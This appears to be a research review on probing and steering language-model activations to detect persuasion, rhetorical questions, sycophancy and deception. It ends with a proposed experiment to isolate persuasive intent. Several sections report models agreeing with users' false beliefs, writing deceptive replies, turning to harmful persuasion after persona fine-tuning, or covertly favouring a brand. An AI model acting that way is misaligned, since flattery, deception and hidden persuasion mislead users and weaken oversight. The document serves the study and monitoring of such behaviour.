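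#### Personality scores that follow the conversation

The personality probes gave mixed results, and no method was best for every trait. Low agreeableness or high neuroticism scores at turns 3 to 5 identified many of the listeners who later refused, but this may not be evidence about personality. In one conversation, the neuroticism score was highest where the listener was refusing to donate. In another, it fell to its minimum when the listener promised 50 cents to a charity. Agreeing to donate doesn't change a person's neuroticism, so these probes probably detect some of the same acceptance and refusal as the outcome probe.

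#### Why these probes do not locate intent

In the charity conversations, the persuader wanted a donation whether or not the listener gave one. The persuader's intent is therefore the same in both classes of the outcome probe, so the probe can't learn to detect it. Training a probe for intent would also require conversations in which the speaker only provided information about the charity.

Llama also processed dialogues between people or other models rather than taking part in them, so its activations could at most represent someone else's aim. Jaipersaud and colleagues used existing dialogues for convenience, but they expect such probes to be most useful on a model while it is persuading someone. They did not change any activations, so their results can't show whether Llama would use this information in its own replies.

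*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) studies the model as the listener. It selects questions that a model answers correctly until a persuasive prompt leads it to choose a particular wrong option. Probes on the input to a few attention heads then separate the correct option from the wrong one. The probes concern how persuasion changes the model's answer, which is closer to the outcome of persuasion than to the speaker's aim.

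### Rhetorical questions

A resident who asks "Hasn't the council wasted enough of our money?" is probably criticising the council rather than requesting a figure. Rhetorical questions like this are a narrower target than persuasion as a whole, and annotators can label them individually. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes trained on different collections of rhetorical questions find the same direction.

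One collection had 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the tweet before it, and the other had 971 questions from Reddit, each within its paragraph. People labelled every question as rhetorical or informational. The researchers ran the texts through Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B and reduced each activation to the 64 main directions of variation for that collection. They compared the mean difference with two trained linear probes, one of them a logistic regression.

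On the last token, the mean difference had an AUC of about 0.60 to 0.65 in the early layers and about 0.8 in deeper ones. The trained probes reached about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter questions and 0.8 to 0.85 on the Reddit questions. Mean pooling, which often helped in the Llama study of film reviews, didn't improve these results and was unstable across layers on Reddit. The last token may be more useful here because a question's rhetorical force depends on how it fits with everything before it, whereas a positive word is informative anywhere in a review.

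#### Similar accuracy from different directions

Probes trained on one collection and tested on the other still had an AUC of about 0.7 to 0.8. But the directions from the two collections had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4 and ranked the same questions differently.

To compare the rankings, the researchers took the 20% of questions that scored highest on each direction and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was often below 0.2, which means that the two sets shared less than a third of their questions. Random rankings would share about a fifth, for an index of 0.11. The questions ranked as most rhetorical therefore differed largely between the two directions. The overlap was greater for the least rhetorical questions, where the index was about 0.3 to 0.4.

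The highest-scoring examples suggest a reason. The Reddit direction gave high scores to questions that organise a long argument, such as a series about whether human achievements matter. The Twitter direction gave high scores to short, informal questions, including a joke at the end of a paragraph of legal advice. One of its three highest-ranked examples was a sincere request for information about child visitation rights.

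Yao and colleagues conclude that models represent rhetorical questions along several directions rather than one. The examples support this, but sampling noise could also lower the cosine similarity between directions from different collections, since the Reddit training set had only 384 questions. Using a different set of 64 dimensions for each collection could lower it further. Comparing directions from two random halves of the Twitter data, each cut down to 384 questions, would show how much of the difference comes from noise.

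Even within one collection, the mean difference and the trained probes shared only about 40% of their highest-scoring questions (an index of 0.25), so a change of website or subject can't explain the disagreement. Tam's mean difference and logistic regression diverged in a similar way on political tweets.

#### Steering towards rhetorical questions

The researchers also steered Qwen3-32B with the mean difference from the Twitter data. They asked it for one short follow-up question to each of 400 contexts. GPT-5.1 rated the questions from 1 (purely informational) to 10 (strongly rhetorical). The ratings rose with the steering strength and reached about 7 for several layers at the highest strength. Steering at layers 38, 43 and 45 had the largest effects.

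So the direction affects what Qwen writes, although the experiment included no random directions for comparison. The experiment doesn't show persuasive intent, because the scoring is based on wording. Its instructions list a "highly persuasive tone" and an obvious implied answer as signs of a rhetorical question.

### Sycophancy in the model's own replies

Sycophancy is closer to an aim of the model because it concerns how the model treats its user. Anthropic's researchers changed how sycophantic Claude was by steering it with emotion vectors. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that correspond to sycophancy itself.

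#### Agreement crossed with correctness

The researchers independently varied whether a reply agrees with the user's claim and whether it is correct. If a user believes 18 − 12 = 5, the reply "5" is sycophantic agreement and "6" is correct disagreement. If the user believes the answer is 6, the reply "6" is genuine agreement and "5" is incorrect disagreement. The researchers also varied whether the reply contained exaggerated praise, such as "You are brilliant."

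The study drew its questions from arithmetic and eight collections of simple facts. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, it kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 40 of 50 attempts when the user expressed no opinion. The model also had to give the correct answer a clearly higher probability than any other answer.

The main model was Qwen3-30B-Instruct. For each behaviour, the researchers took the mean difference between replies that showed it and all other replies, reading the token that ends the reply. These are the cosine similarities between the resulting directions:

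| Layers | Sycophantic and genuine agreement | Praise and either kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | About 0.99 | Below 0.2 |
| By 25 | About 0.07 | Below 0.2 |
| From 30 | Moderate again | Below 0.2 |

The early layers separated agreement from disagreement but hardly separated the two kinds of agreement. In layers 20 to 30, the directions separated the two kinds with an AUC above 0.97. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

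The result for praise helps show whether models separate tone from content. The researchers varied praise independently of correctness and found that its direction was nearly at right angles to the directions for both kinds of agreement throughout the model. However, this is an easy case because the praise was a separate phrase added to the answer, whereas a loaded verb such as "slashed" expresses an attitude and reports a fact in the same word.

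#### Steering one behaviour at a time

The researchers then steered each behaviour and measured the change in all three. Averaged over Qwen's layers, the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and changed the more affected of the other two behaviours by 1.0 point. For the praise direction, the changes were 9.3 and 0.4 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the praise direction was less selective, changing praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

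The effects were much smaller on harder questions about common misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport. Qwen agreed with the user's false belief 49.8% of the time before steering. Adding the sycophantic direction at a very high strength raised this to 52.7%, and subtracting it lowered it to 45.3%.

#### Two behaviours or two ingredients

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate and can be steered independently. Their results also fit a simpler description, with one direction for agreement and another for correctness.

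Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and the second is 1 if the reply is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Sycophantic agreement is then at (1, −1), and the other three kinds of reply average (−1/3, 1/3). Subtracting this average from (1, −1) gives a sycophantic direction of (4/3, −4/3). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (4/3, 4/3), which is at right angles to the sycophantic direction.

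If an early layer represents correctness only weakly, with a second coordinate of 0.1 or −0.1, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98. As the model computes whether the answer is correct, this coordinate grows in magnitude and the similarity falls towards zero. The two coordinates therefore reproduce the main change in the table without a separate direction for sycophancy.

The selective steering could also arise because adding the sycophantic direction pushes the model both to agree and to give a wrong answer. Both pushes favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement can remain unchanged. Tigges and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with their sentiment direction.

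A useful test would check whether the difference between genuine and sycophantic agreement also separates right answers from wrong ones when the user has expressed no opinion. If it did, it would be tracking correctness rather than how the model treats the user.

#### Before and after the reply

Evidence of intent depends on which token is measured. In Llama 3.3 70B, Vennemeyer and colleagues' sycophancy directions had AUCs of 0.97 on arithmetic and 1.00 on general claims when measured at the token that ends the reply. Two tokens earlier, the AUCs were 0.68 and 0.56. The directions therefore describe a reply that is already complete. A model could give a sycophantic answer and represent it as sycophantic only afterwards.

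*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) probes Llama 3 8B at the last token before the reply. Activations there predicted whether the model would agree with the user on new topics, with an AUC of 0.81 at layer 8, 0.77 at layer 16 and 0.72 at layer 24. This is better evidence of something like a plan, but a probe could also succeed by recognising the sort of opinion that Llama usually accepts. Steering at layers 8 and 16 had effects not specific to the target behaviour, and steering at layer 24 did almost nothing.

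### Persona vectors and attempts to persuade

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as evil or sycophancy. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on text that shows the trait and on text that doesn't. Researchers can use it to monitor or suppress the trait.

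*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested whether steering a model towards an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating persona makes it try to persuade more often. It applied a vector for each persona at layers 15, 20 and 25. The models showed the traits, but their attempts to persuade didn't consistently increase and became slightly rarer in most categories. The main exception was the hallucinating persona, whose attempts to persuade people about conspiracy theories rose from 24% to 28%.

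Steering produced an evil character without producing more persuasion, which is some of the clearest evidence that a model's manner can change independently of its attempts to persuade. Monitoring the projection onto an "evil" vector would therefore not reliably detect those attempts.

*Emergent Persuasion* reports that additional training on text with the evil persona, by contrast, led to harmful persuasion, and that attempts to persuade users of harmless facts fell from 91% to 6%. The paper interprets this fall as a sign that the model was arguing for falsehoods instead, but the fall alone shows only that the model had mostly stopped arguing for the facts. The result also doesn't identify a direction that represents the aim to persuade, because training changes weights throughout a model.

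### Recognising an aim and having one

No published probe seems to isolate persuasive intent in text that a model itself writes. In the closest work, researchers have compared how a model represents other speakers' deception with what happens when the model itself deceives.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) trained a probe on models' activations while they judged whether a response was deceptive, then applied the same direction to their activations while they wrote deceptive responses. The AUC of 0.66 to 0.69 was above 0.5 but within the range for random directions, whose 95th percentile was 0.73 in one model and 0.82 in the other. The paper notes that the comparison wasn't decisive, but the result gives no evidence that recognising deception and engaging in it share a direction.

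Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring intent. They told Llama 3.1 8B that it was either an honest or a deceptive assistant, then started its reply with the same unfinished factual statement in both cases, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Because the words of the reply were identical, any difference in the model's activations came from the instructions.

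Probes separated the honest and deceptive conditions almost perfectly at layer 12. They also worked on new scenarios in which the honest and deceptive answers had identical wording, with an AUC of up to 0.992. But when a character with a reason to lie gave different honest and deceptive answers, the best probe reached an AUC of only 0.706. The probes may therefore have detected what the instructions said about honesty, rather than an aim that also appears in other situations.

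Steering changed Llama's judgement more than its behaviour. Adding the mean difference made Llama more likely to call an honest transcript deceptive, but when a language model rated Llama's own steered replies for deception on a scale from 1 to 10, the ratings moved by at most 1.4 points. Similarly, an intervention that changes a model's answer to "Is this persuasive?" may not affect whether the model tries to persuade.

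### A test for persuasive intent

These results suggest an experiment that crosses aim with tone. A researcher could ask an open model about heating and vary its instructions in four ways:

| | Plain tone | Enthusiastic tone |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Explain heat pumps soberly so the user can decide | Explain heat pumps with enthusiasm so the user can decide |
| Persuade | Soberly get the user to choose a heat pump | Get the user to choose a heat pump, with enthusiasm |

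The researcher would read the activation at the last token before the reply. That token is the same in all four conditions, and the model hasn't yet written any words that could reveal the label. A probe trained on the plain instructions should then distinguish the aims under the enthusiastic instructions, and vice versa.

The probe could still succeed by detecting a phrase such as "get the user to". So the test instructions should imply the aim without stating it, for example by saying that the company earns a commission on each heat pump sold. A matching control would mention a commission that the company earns whatever the user chooses. If the probe works only when the instructions state the aim, it is probably detecting their wording.

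Next, the researcher would have the model process the same argument as its own reply under each instruction, as Bajwa and Poesio did with facts. Because the wording is identical, it can't explain a difference between the aims. For replies that the model writes freely, people would match the tone, and a classifier based on word counts should be unable to distinguish the aims. As a further check, the researcher could train probes on several writing styles, such as formal and poetic, and test them on unseen styles, as *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) does.

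Researchers could test whether the direction represents the model's own aim by asking the model to summarise an advertisement written by someone else. If the projection is as high as when the model is trying to persuade, the direction probably represents persuasion in general.

#### Changing the aim without changing the tone

The intervention is the most important part. The researcher would subtract the proposed direction just before the reply when the model is instructed to persuade, and add it when the model is instructed to inform. The main measurement should be which facts the model includes, since a polite tone doesn't rule out persuasion. The researcher could count how often replies mention that installing a heat pump is expensive, or recommend a boiler when the user's circumstances favour one.

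Subtracting the direction should make the model mention these disadvantages more often without changing ratings of its tone. Steering along a direction for enthusiasm should change the tone but not the choice of facts. Random directions of equal length would be a basic control. A direction for brevity would be a stricter one, because a shorter reply may leave out disadvantages for lack of space.

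Even a clear result would concern an aim that the instructions gave the model. To study an aim that the user didn't request, a researcher could train one copy of a model to favour a brand and another copy on similar text without that preference, then ask both questions that don't call for a recommendation. Suppose the direction from the first experiment were more active in the copy with the preference, and removing it brought competing brands back into that copy's answers. The direction would then be much harder to explain as one for persuasive wording or for following instructions.
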